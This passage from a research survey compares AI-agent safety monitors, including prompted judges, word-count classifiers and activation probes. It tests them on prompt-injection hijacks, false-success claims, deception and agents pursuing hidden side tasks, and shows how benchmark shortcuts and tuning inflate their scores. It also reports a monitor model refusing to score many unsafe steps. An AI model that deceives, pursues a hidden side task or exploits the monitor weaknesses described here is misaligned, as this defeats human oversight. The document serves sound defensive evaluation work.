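They also tested the detector on seven sets of arithmetic and financial problems, which agents solved with a calculator. It beat the text embedding on six of the seven. It beat transcript length on four, tied on one and lost on two, by 0.11 on a set of 100 runs and by 0.05 on a set of 300. Comparing it only with the embedding would therefore have made its advantage look more consistent.

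### Step position

Some monitors also flag the step where a run went wrong, so a reviewer doesn't have to read the whole trace. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on three smaller sets of failed customer-service runs. Always choosing the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, while their activation method, which chooses the step with the highest z_t, was correct 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. A GPT-4o judge also did worse than the last-step rule on all three sets.

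The rule does so well because of how they labelled the runs. They replayed each failed run on a fresh database and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. If a step made the goal unreachable, they labelled it decisive. Only 66 of the 596 failures in the main test set (11.1%) have such a step. In the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach, so by convention they labelled the point where it stopped, which is usually at or near the end of the run.

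Short runs make guessing even easier. In the set where the rule was right 88% of the time, 14 of the 34 failed runs have only one action, so any rule is right on those runs. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only 38 failures whose decisive step was confirmed by replay, the best position rule was right 44.2% of the time, against 42.5% for a random guess.

The convention also puts language-model judges at a disadvantage, since they tend to pick an early root cause. When the prompt for one open model explained that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another, so much of its original error came from using a different definition of "decisive". The last-step rule was still more accurate, at 88% and 67%.

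To correct for position, Naagarajan and Streif score three rules on each dataset, which always name the first, the middle or the last step. They pick the best rule on a random half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and average over many such splits. This keeps the baseline from benefiting from a choice made on its own test data. The positional lift of a method f is

L(f) = Acc(f) − A_pos,

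where Acc(f) is the share of runs in which the method names the labelled step and A_pos is the accuracy of the best position rule. Each lift comes with an interval and a significance test, and they correct the tests for the number of comparisons.

On the retail set, an accuracy of 12% against the rule's 96% gives a lift of −0.84. A reliably positive lift means that the method used information the three rules lack. A method that makes good use of the run's content can still have a negative lift, because a rule can score higher by matching a labelling convention. Dividing the lift by its largest possible value, 1 − A_pos, would put datasets on a common scale, but it breaks down when the rule is nearly perfect, giving −23.3 for the retail set.

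One study examined 14 splits of five benchmarks and tested 30 pairs of a method and its matched position rule. Only six pairs had a significant positive lift after correction. All six used language models to find the first wrong step in ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which position is a weak predictor of the label. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on all four ProcessBench subsets and Mistral-24B on two. On the easiest subset, Qwen2.5-7B named the right step 52% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the best position rule. No method tested on agent traces had a significant positive lift.

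Several published systems did better on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. Naagarajan and Streif couldn't rerun the specialist models, whose weights are not public, so they applied the correction to ten accuracies from the original papers. Six kept a clear advantage:

| Runs | Best position rule | Systems that clearly beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 126 algorithm-generated | Always first, 15.9% | RAFFLES 51.6%; AgenTracer 42.9% with the task's answer and 37.3% without it; CORRECT 38.1% |
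| 58 hand-crafted | Always last, 12.1% | CHIEF 29.3%; RAFFLES 27.6% |

The best result on the hand-crafted runs in the paper that introduced Who&When was 8.6%, lower than the last-step rule's result. CHIEF and RAFFLES have real advantages on these runs, but the size of those advantages is uncertain because both intervals start at a lift of only 0.02.

Three rules also cover only a few of the possible simple baselines. On the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the first step. The best result from the benchmark's own paper, 25.4%, is just below this second-step baseline. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score well above it, although Naagarajan and Streif did not repeat their significance tests against the stronger rule.

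A rule that always names the last step would fail on other data. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) places the decisive step in 47 failed coding-agent runs at a median of 28% of the way through, and never at the last step alone. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that no fixed positional guess succeeds on Traverse, the benchmark of long runs it introduces. Researchers therefore need to test position rules on each dataset separately.

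### Word counts and fixed phrases

Abbasi and colleagues looked for the words that let word counts reach an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark. The token "2026" appears in 74.2% of benign training runs but only 4.6% of attacked ones. Yet removing all digits, anonymising names or masking details of the invented companies and users changed the AUROC by at most 0.001. The generator's templates for benign and attacked runs differ by so many words that removing a few has little effect.

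AgentDojo consists of recorded runs by real models, but its attacks reuse the same wording. A word-count classifier trained on some of its user tasks and tested on others reached 0.996. Abbasi and colleagues then tried an even simpler rule, which flags any run containing one of five fixed attack strings. These strings occur in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no benign run. A rule that only answers yes or no has an AUROC of

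(1 + recall − false-positive rate) ÷ 2,

so this one scores (1 + 0.996 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.998.

The strings are part of the text the attacker planted, so the rule detects an attempted attack, whether or not the agent obeyed. They also occur in 94.7% of the 4,987 runs in which the attack failed. If those runs count as safe, the rule flags about 88% of all safe runs, and its AUROC falls to about 0.56. The benchmark includes the failed attacks, but a researcher who leaves them out of the test won't see that the rule relies on this shortcut.

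Phrase lists can also be very weak baselines. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested filters that look for injected instructions in single prompts, a simpler task than judging an agent trace. Their rule-based baseline flags prompts that match hand-written patterns for attacks such as overriding instructions or extracting the system prompt. On the main test set it raised no false alarms but found only 3.5% of the attacks, for an F1 of 0.067. A classifier on counts of words and word pairs reached 0.966, and their best fine-tuned neural model, based on DeBERTa, reached 0.988. The neural model's gain is 0.921 over the pattern list and 0.023 over the word counts.

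The gain over word counts is small partly because a language model wrote about a quarter of the test prompts by paraphrasing others. These paraphrases have more uniform wording, which helps a word-count classifier. Without them, the gain rises to 0.036. A surface-text baseline can therefore make a new monitor look less useful than it is if the test data suit the baseline.

Shire and Kim also collected 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or otherwise resemble attacks. The pattern list, which had flagged no harmless prompt in the main test, flagged 22.9% of these. The trained classifiers flagged even more:

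| | Word counts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the main test | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| False-positive rate, security-related prompts from public collections | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| False-positive rate, prompts written to resemble attacks | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa does clearly better on prompts from public collections, but word counts do better on prompts written for the test. The neural models evidently learned some shortcuts of their own, perhaps the same security vocabulary, although Shire and Kim offer that only as a hypothesis. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how often the filters would block ordinary users.

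*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found a similar change in ranking. Neural models led on the ordinary test set and the main set of prompts from other sources, but a simple word-based model remained competitive on a benchmark with deliberately misleading safe prompts.

### Doubting the monitor or the benchmark

If a word-count baseline scores as well as a new monitor, the monitor may add nothing. Or the monitor may judge the agent's behaviour well, but the benchmark can't show it because any method that picks up the stock phrases already scores near 1. Scores on that benchmark alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

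A better test is to run the monitor and the word-count baseline, without retraining, on data that lacks the shortcut. If the monitor's score holds and the baseline's falls to chance, the monitor was doing something useful that the original benchmark couldn't reveal. If both scores hold, the simple rule is good enough for both datasets. If both fall to chance, the monitor probably relied on a shortcut too, unless the new data is too difficult to classify with the kind of information the monitor uses.

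Researchers can check that last possibility by training and testing the same kind of detector within the new dataset. If it does well there, the new data contains the information it needs, and the original detector failed because of what it had learned from the old data.

Abbasi and colleagues did both tests. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, then trained the same designs on AgentDojo itself, keeping the user tasks in training and test separate. They also ran AlignmentCheck, the released monitor prompt, which needs no training on either benchmark:

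| Detector | AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten summary features | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Summary features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Neural network on the tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck, no training | 0.856 | 0.930 | n/a |

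All five detectors trained on AgentDrift fell to chance on AgentDojo. The tool-sequence network, the step embeddings and the word counts did well when trained on AgentDojo, so they had learned patterns from AgentDrift that did not carry over. The ten summary features reached only 0.741 when trained on AgentDojo, below the 0.80 that Abbasi and colleagues set as reasonable, so their failure was partly due to weak features.

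On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck trails the word counts by 0.143, and a reader who saw only that benchmark would reasonably have discarded it. On AgentDojo, it leads the transferred word counts by 0.410. Counting failed attacks as safe narrows the lead to 0.290, which is still very large. The comparison may somewhat overstate AlignmentCheck's advantage, because Meta evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark. It also excludes a word-count classifier trained on AgentDojo, which scores 0.996 there and would be the right baseline for anyone who expects the same attack strings in deployment.

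A transfer test needs data from a different source. Abbasi and colleagues also removed one of AgentDrift's five domains and all its tools from training, then tested on that domain. The word counts still scored between 0.980 and 0.996 because the same generator had written every domain. A researcher who relied on that split would have concluded that the word counts generalise well.

Even a good transfer test doesn't show why a monitor failed. AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in who wrote the runs, how the attacks work, which tools the agents have and what the labels mean. Changing one factor at a time makes the cause easier to identify. Naagarajan and Streif did this with the language model that plays the customer. When they replaced GPT-4o with an open model and kept the agent's settings the same, the text embedding's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, because the embedding had depended on which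 model wrote the customer's messages. Their activation detector's AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

Researchers can remove the run-length shortcut within a single dataset by comparing each failed run only with successful runs that have the same number of steps. Step count then scores exactly 0.5, so any higher score comes from something else. This requires many successful runs of each length, and Naagarajan and Streif had only 64 successful runs in total. A monitor that fails this test could still be useful if longer runs are riskier in deployment, but counting steps would find those runs with less computation.

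A gain over a content-blind baseline can also reverse when an agent gets new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of a growing share of AgentDrift's tools at test time. The tool-sequence network beat the ten summary features by 0.106 when every name was known. When every name was hidden, its score fell to 0.674, which was 0.156 below that of the summary features, since they don't use the names of individual tools. The network had a placeholder for unknown tools, but the placeholder never appeared in its training data. Hiding a fifth of the names during training didn't lower the network's score when the names were known. It raised the score with all names hidden to 0.794, which was still below the summary features' 0.830.

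## Strong baselines: prompted monitors, trained classifiers and activation probes

A monitor that beats step counts and word counts still has to beat whatever a developer would otherwise use, which could be a prompted language model, a classifier trained on labelled runs, or an activation probe. These methods are harder to compare fairly than simple rules because each has its own inputs, training data, compute requirements and tuning history. If two methods differ in any of these, part of the performance gap between them comes from that difference.

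Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proposes that researchers specify such conditions in writing for every claim about an activation probe. Gao lists eight: the behaviour to predict, the information a text-based baseline may see, the cases that must not appear in both training and test data, the moment when the monitor scores the run, the unit for counting alarms, the baseline's own data and computing power, the rule for setting the threshold, and the costs. A paper that reports only two AUROCs leaves most of these unspecified.

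### The same information at the same moment

A monitor that reads a finished run has an advantage over one that must decide before the agent acts. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked agents, the probe and the text baseline both stop just after the agent receives a tool output with planted instructions and before it responds. Both methods then predict whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal, so the probe can't win by seeing more of the run.

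Human reviewers need the same conditions as the monitor. A person who reads only the agent's last message is a weak baseline for a monitor that reads every tool output. Reviewers' instructions and the time they have also affect the result, as a prompt and a computing budget do for a model. Reviewers and the monitor should also judge the same traces, which the students and models in Li and colleagues' comparison did not.

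### Prompting as tuning

A prompted monitor needs no training, but one prompt run once may be a weak baseline. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how much the prompt matters when language models try to detect false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but has not. The runs come from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service and checks the final state of the database.

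Advani tried five language models as judges, each with five prompts. One prompt asked only whether the agent had completed the task. The other four hid the agent's closing message, hid everything the agent wrote, supplied a checklist of five criteria, or asked for a turn-by-turn review.

| Judge | AUROC, plain question | Worst of five prompts | Best of five prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
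| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.458 | 0.545 | Agent's text hidden |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.640 | Closing message hidden |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.479 | 0.538 | Checklist |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.573 | Plain question |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.554 | Closing message hidden |

Depending on the judge, the AUROCs of the best and worst prompts differ by 0.056 to 0.087. Someone could report that difference as a gain by calling the worse prompt the baseline and the better one the new method. Some of the difference is noise, because the test compared only about 95 false successes with about 105 real ones, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.04. Noise also tends to raise the highest of the 25 scores, yet that score is only 0.640, which makes the judges' failure more convincing.

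The judges failed because they took confident wording as a sign of completion. They did no better when Advani also gave them the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent never had. With it, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632, GPT-4o 0.529 and Llama 0.528.

Trying five fixed prompts is still only a small amount of tuning. A developer would read the judge's mistakes on some labelled runs, revise the prompt and perhaps add worked examples. The results show that these 25 combinations are poor monitors for false success, not that language models can't detect it.

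On AppWorld, Advani's second benchmark, adding a checklist to the prompt improved one judge model and made two others worse. AppWorld's agents operate personal apps, and the judges saw only the sequence of calls the agent made to those apps. They were given a checklist stating that an agent can't complete a task that requires changing data if it only reads data. This raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.394 to 0.537, but it lowered Llama's from 0.505 to 0.384 and Sonnet's from 0.368 to 0.274. A researcher who developed the checklist on GPT-4o and then used it with Sonnet would have reported a weaker baseline than Sonnet achieved without it.

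The AppWorld comparison has a more basic problem. All 200 runs were failures, but the agent had claimed success in half of them and reported failure in the other half. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was always "no". A judge that gave this answer with equal confidence every time would score exactly 0.5, so a low AUROC here doesn't show that the judge was wrong. Sonnet's 0.274 is so far below chance that its scores evidently separate the two groups. Reversing them would give 0.726, but nobody would know to do that without some labelled runs.

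On tau2-bench, the question given to the judges does match the labels, because the judges had to tell false successes from real ones. The tau2-bench result is therefore much better evidence against the judges than the AppWorld result.

### The training data behind a win

Much simpler methods beat the judges on both benchmarks. A logistic regression on TF-IDF weighted counts of call names reached an AUROC of 0.849 on tau2-bench and 0.915 on AppWorld. Boosted decision trees on the same counts reached 0.825 and 0.953, and a fine-tuned neural model with 184 million parameters reached 0.827 and 0.923. Advani kept training tasks out of the test data. The boosted trees take about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge takes about four seconds.

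The classifiers, however, learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark, and the judges had none. The tau2-bench collection contains 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. Advani also reports what happens to the logistic regression when it gets less help:

| Method | Labelled runs it learned from | AUROC on tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | None | 0.640 |
| Logistic regression | Another domain only (airline for retail, or the reverse) | 0.696 |
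| Logistic regression | Another domain, plus 50 to 100 runs of each class from the new one | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | Other tasks from the same domains | 0.849 |

The classifier leads the judge by 0.209 when it has training runs from the same domains and by 0.056 when it doesn't. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judge's test sample also included a third domain, telecom, but most of the lead depends on labels from the domain. Those labels are cheap enough that a company could collect them for its own agent. A fair comparison would then give the judge the same one or two hundred runs, to use as examples in its prompt, to choose among prompts or for fine-tuning.

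The way Advani labelled the tau2-bench runs may also favour classifiers that count words. A failed run counts as a false success only if its closing message contains a phrase such as "successfully" and no admission of failure. The positives are therefore the failures that sound most like successes, which helps a method that learns wording and hurts a judge that relies on confident wording. Advani checked for this by removing the thirty strongest trigger words, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, against 0.934 for the closing message alone. Both checks make it unlikely that the classifier just copied the labelling rule. The problem doesn't arise on AppWorld, because the labels come from a status that the agent writes to a database and the features are the names of calls.

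A judge can also be useful even if it scores lower than the classifier. Advani combined the classifier's score with the best judge's, weighted 75 to 25, and the AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.855. The judge evidently caught some false successes that the classifier missed. For a company that already runs one monitor, how much a second would add is often more relevant than which one scores higher alone.

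### Released guards and borrowed probes

A released guard model is convenient to use as a baseline because somebody else has already trained it. But if the researcher trains the new method on data that resembles the test and leaves the guard as it is, the comparison mostly measures the benefit of that data. *Agent Safety From Within* makes it possible to see how much, since it tests the same kind of probe in three ways. All figures below are for the plain probe on the language model Qwen3-4B, averaged over six benchmarks:

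| Comparison | Probe's gain in points |
|---|---|
| Against the strongest released guard, with the probe trained on part of all six benchmarks | +18.4 |
| Against the same guard, with each test benchmark left out of the probe's training | +1.5 |
| Against Qwen3-4B itself, fully fine-tuned on the same data as the probe | −3.5 |

The strongest guard has the same number of parameters as the probe's model and comes from the same model family, so size and generation don't explain the drop from 18.4 to 1.5. The likely reason is that each benchmark has its own definition of "unsafe", which a method can learn by training on part of the benchmark. A released guard hasn't had that training. It didn't lack data in general, since its makers generated over 100,000 traces and kept about half, while each probe in the second comparison learned from about 7,900.

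Only the third comparison gives both methods the same data, and there the plain probe trails full fine-tuning by 3.5 points on Qwen3-4B and 4.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. A readout that draws on several layers is about as accurate as full fine-tuning, scoring 2.0 points higher on Qwen and 0.4 lower on Llama. Adding that readout to the fine-tuned models raised their scores by 2.3 points on Qwen and 1.2 on Llama.

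Another risk is that a published probe may perform poorly with its default settings. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) retrained a well-known deception probe on Gemma 2 9B. The probe learns from simple facts that the model repeats under two opposite instructions, which by default tell it to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. This default version had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. On one set, in which the model has an incentive to misstate facts it knows, the score was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

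The same recipe scored 0.697 on that set with a pair of instructions about being dishonest under pressure. A new detector that scored 0.70 would gain 0.326 over the probe with default instructions and 0.003 over the probe with better ones. Most of the difference between those gains comes from the default probe pointing the wrong way, since reversing its scores would give 0.626.

Natarajan and colleagues picked the winning pair of instructions by its score on the test data, so 0.697 is somewhat inflated. The result probably isn't luck, though, because they picked the same pair in nine of ten repeats when choosing on a random half of that set. Over all ten sets, choosing the best pair for each raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. A single pair chosen in advance on separate samples raised it only to 0.721, which is the fairer estimate for someone who doesn't know what kind of deception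 to expect.

They also trained 2,000 versions of the probe to see which settings matter. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the choice of training facts for 2.5%. A researcher could therefore tune the layer and facts extensively and still have a weak baseline. Probes trained and tested on the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations were not the problem. The 0.374 applies only to one pair of sentences on one dataset, and citing it as the performance of activation probes would be misleading.

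### Activation probes against prompted monitors

Researchers disagree about whether activation probes are better than language models that read the trace. Up to 2025, some studies found probes as good as text monitors or better, while others found that probes added nothing or raised alarms on fiction and role-play. One 2025 benchmark, described by Natarajan and colleagues, compared a text monitor alone with the same kind of monitor combined with a probe, which directly tests whether access to the activations adds anything.

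The strongest recent result in favour of probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant says something it has reason to believe is false. They then tested the probes on agents with a hidden side task in two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. After each step of a run, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". The baselines were language models that read the transcript up to that step and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

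On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor reached 0.977. On BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The probe's advantage is larger at low false-positive rates, but even there it depends on how the researchers handled some awkward cases.

In a test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the monitor Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 3,434 of the 21,720 steps taken by an agent built on Qwen3.5-397B, mostly because the provider's filter classified them as requests about cyberattacks. It refused about half of the unsafe steps and about 5% of the safe ones. If a refusal counts as no alarm, the monitor's AUROC falls to chance or below. If the refused steps are dropped, the monitor is judged on fewer than half of the unsafe ones. The researchers counted a refusal as the highest possible suspicion score, which gives the highest AUROC of these rules. But about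 5% of safe steps then have the maximum score, so no threshold can hold false alarms to 1%, and the monitor's recall at that rate is zero.

A company that buys monitoring from the same provider would get the same refusals, so the result is relevant to its choice of monitor. But the result doesn't measure how well Opus 5.5 can judge a trace. The most reliable baselines on SHADE-Arena were open-weight models, which the researchers could run themselves. One of them, Kimi K3, refused none of the steps it scored there.

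On BashArena, the external monitors scored only every fourth step and the last one, to save money. This covers 26% to 28% of the steps. Comparing their scores with a probe's scores on all steps would mix two different tests, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also computed the probe's AUROC on the same steps as each monitor:

| Agent | Probe | Best text monitor on the same steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 (Claude Haiku 5.5) |
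| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 (Claude Haiku 5.5) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.978 (Kimi K3 itself) |

The probe leads in every row, and the labels are very unlikely to be the reason. Haiku 5.5 was both the labeller and one of the monitors, so any errors it makes in both roles would raise its own score as a monitor.

The choice of question is a more serious concern. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared three questions on the test transcripts. They used the general one quoted above for SHADE-Arena and a more specific one, which asks about a hidden side task, for BashArena. On the Qwen agent, the specific question raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over the general one. The probe leads Haiku 5.5 by 0.004, so it would very probably have lost with the general question. The researchers switched because the general question caused false alarms on long runs, but choosing a question this way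 is still tuning on the test data, and the text monitors all shared the same prompts. Trying a few other prompts for Haiku could easily have raised its AUROC by 0.004 as well.

The text monitors and the probes also had different information. The text monitors were given neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, which contained its side task. Kimi K3's chat format keeps earlier reasoning in the context, so the probe on that agent had access to it. The lead of 0.013 in the last row therefore isn't a matched comparison. Reasoning doesn't always help a probe, though. Keeping the reasoning lowered the AUROC on the two smaller Nemotron models and changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest.

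The system prompt could matter more, because a probe that reads activations computed with the side-task instruction in context could detect the instruction itself, which is hidden from text monitors. The labels limit this advantage. Steps before the agent starts its side task count as safe, and a probe that only detected the instruction would flag them. A probe could still use the absence of the instruction to rule out the honest runs.

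Together, the results are good evidence that a probe that takes little compute can match a prompted frontier model on these two benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that the probe is better, and they don't establish whether the activations contain information that a reader couldn't get from the text.

### The information-ceiling argument

Gao gives a short proof that, in one sense, they can't. Let O be everything the text reader may see, Y the outcome to predict, and A = f_θ(O) the activations that a model with fixed weights θ computes from O. Anyone who knows O can work out A, so learning A changes nothing:

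P(Y | O, A) = P(Y | O), and therefore I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, the amount that A reveals about Y once O is known. Any probe h(A) is also a rule on the text, namely h(f_θ(O)). The best possible text reader is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe. If a probe beats a text baseline, the baseline must have missed something that was in the text.

The proof is correct, but it applies to an ideal reader, which nobody has. A whole number determines its prime factors, but if the number is very large, it still helps to have the factors written down. Activations may likewise make explicit what a text reader could work out only with a great deal of data or computing. A gain over an actual text baseline can therefore be real and useful without showing that the model has information missing from the text.

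Gao therefore separates claims that papers often conflate. If a probe ranks new cases well, the activations make the information accessible. If the probe also beats a text baseline that has the same information at the same moment, it adds something to that particular baseline. To claim that probes need less data or computing, a researcher must compare the methods at equal amounts of each.

Gao also ran matched comparisons in four settings. The text baseline uses only words in the first and adds predictions from a language model with 14 billion parameters in the other three:

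| What the methods predict | Text baseline | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Whether a hijacked agent will pursue the attacker's goal | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Whether a browser agent's task will fail | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

The probe has the higher AUROC in every setting, by 0.005 to 0.036. Gao accepts that activations add something only in the first two settings, the first of which uses data from 2025 work on high-stakes probes. In the last setting, the 95% interval for the gain from combining both methods runs from −0.010 to 0.057. For hijacked agents, the text baseline scored higher than the probe in cross-validation before the test (0.902 against 0.892). The settings differ too much to show whether a better text reader shrinks the gain, but the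 results don't contradict the argument.

A more direct test is to train the text monitor on the probe's data. *Agent Safety From Within* fine-tuned the whole model on the same traces as the probe. The probe had a large lead over released guard models but not over this fine-tuned model, and only the more elaborate readout matched it, as one would expect if the earlier lead came from the limits of the text baseline. In *Telling FIBS*, the corresponding baseline would be a language model fine-tuned on the same 153,000 transcripts as the probes, which would show how much of their performance comes from the training data.

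The argument holds only if O contains everything the model computed its activations from. If the text baseline isn't given the system prompt or the reasoning, the ceiling no longer applies, and the probe may outperform the baseline simply because it has more information.

The weights θ must be fixed too. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models to pursue different hidden goals and had both deny the same goal, so that one model was lying and the other was telling the truth. Their probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. A text monitor that isn't told which model it is reading can't do this, because the transcripts look alike and the difference lies in the weights. It could answer easily if it were told what each model had been trained to do, but a developer looking for hidden goals doesn't have that information. Probes could therefore have an advantage in detecting beliefs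 or goals that a model has acquired, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

A trained probe may be unnecessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues included a simple baseline that asks the model itself a yes-or-no question and measures the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". This baseline uses the same context and weights as the probe. On eight models with hidden goals, its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of their best probes. In the tests on agents, however, the probes detected more unsafe steps than this baseline at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding the baseline takes almost no extra work, and it separates the benefit of access to the model from the benefit of training a probe.

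### Computing power and model generation

Probes are attractive mainly because they take little compute to train and run. In *Agent Safety From Within*, the probe has 5,121 trainable parameters and took 0.36 hours to train, compared with 2.11 hours for full fine-tuning. It needs 40 milliseconds per trace, while two guards of the same size need 53 and 215. A monitor that reads the agent's own activations can also reuse computation the agent has already done. Gao found that recording one layer of a 7-billion-parameter agent slowed it by less than 0.1%, not counting the probe itself.

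To handle such differences, researchers can compare the methods at equal cost, for example by letting the language model score only as many steps as the budget allows. Or they can run each method at its best and report the cost beside the score. A comparison that does neither is hard to interpret. In *Telling FIBS*, GPT-6.1 Sol ran at low reasoning effort while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 ran at medium. That may be a sensible way to limit spending, but Sol's score isn't the best it could achieve.

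The age of the judge model matters because prompted monitors improve whenever their underlying models do. Four of Advani's five judges came out before February 2025, while the agents they judged on tau2-bench included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. Sonnet 4.5, the newest judge, had the highest AUROC with all five prompts, which suggests that a judge from 2026 might do better. This isn't certain because Sonnet did worst of the three judges on AppWorld, though the question there was a poor match for the labels. The ceiling of 0.65 applies only to those judges until someone repeats the test with current models, and a paper that cites it as the level a new monitor must beat would be using an outdated baseline.

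The newest model is not always the strongest baseline, as Opus 5.5's refusals show. It is safer to run several current models from different providers, including at least one with open weights, and to record the exact version, reasoning effort and number of refusals for each. With an open model, others can rerun the same baseline after the commercial versions are no longer available.

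## How the threshold and the unit of counting change the gain

Two monitors can have almost the same AUROC but catch very different numbers of unsafe cases. Gao's comparisons of the text baseline with the combined monitor, on high-stakes requests and on refusals, show this. Besides AUROC, Gao measured recall at two false-alarm budgets. A false-alarm budget is the highest false-positive rate that a monitor's operators will accept.

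| Gain of the combined monitor over the text baseline | High-stakes requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Recall at a 5% budget (95% interval) | 26 points (15 to 43) | 11 points (8 to 14) |
| Recall at a 10% budget (95% interval) | 8 points (−2 to 22) | 4 points (1 to 7) |

For high-stakes requests, a paper could truthfully report a gain of 0.018, 26 points, or 8 points with an interval that includes zero. Both analyses are retrospective because Gao had already seen earlier results on these benchmarks. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training set. On the other 762, the gains are 8 and 3 points, and both intervals still exclude zero.

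### Small gaps in AUROC, large gaps in recall

When unsafe runs are rare, the false-positive rates that matter in practice are often below 1%. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, so this range can add at most 0.01 to it. Two monitors could therefore differ by nearly 100 points of recall throughout the range and by only 0.01 in AUROC.

The better monitor by AUROC can also be the worse one at a low budget. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a language model to break its own safety rules. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored safe and malicious examples. The baseline here is a linear probe trained on the same 1,600 examples. On the model Llama-3, averaged over twelve families of attack, they scored as follows:

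| | AUROC | Recall at a 5% budget | Recall at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

MTK beats the probe by 6 points at the 5% threshold but trails it by 24 points at the 1% threshold. At the stricter threshold, MTK flagged 0.6% of safe prompts and the probe flagged 0.4%, so MTK's loss can't be explained by fewer false alarms. MTK's lead in AUROC may be partly due to luck, because its released random seed gave the highest average AUROC on Llama-3 of about 50 seeds that Tehabsim and colleagues tried.

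Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found a similar reversal with Sheltron, a small classifier that looks for planted instructions in the outputs of an agent's tools. Adding the user's request to its input raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its recall at 1% false positives from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the drop may come from the unfamiliar kind of input.

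A researcher who picks between versions of a monitor by AUROC may discard the more useful one. Gao retrained the refusal probe for false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, found after Gao had seen the test data, and the same approach lowered recall at the 5% budget from 71.9% to 57.4%.

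A monitor with a high AUROC can also have high recall at a strict threshold. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa filter caught 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate on test prompts similar to its training data. A reader can't tell from the AUROC alone whether recall at a strict threshold is high or low.

### Setting a threshold and locking it

Recall at a budget depends on a threshold, and a researcher who chooses the threshold on the test data can pick one that happens to suit the new monitor. The usual safeguard has four steps:

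1. Finish training and tuning the monitor, then freeze it.
2. Score a calibration set of safe runs that played no part in the training.
3. Place the threshold so high that only a few of these runs exceed it.
4. Record the threshold and run the test once without moving it.

The threshold can be set without unsafe runs, which are usually the hard ones to collect. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, for example, sets its threshold using only healthy validation runs.

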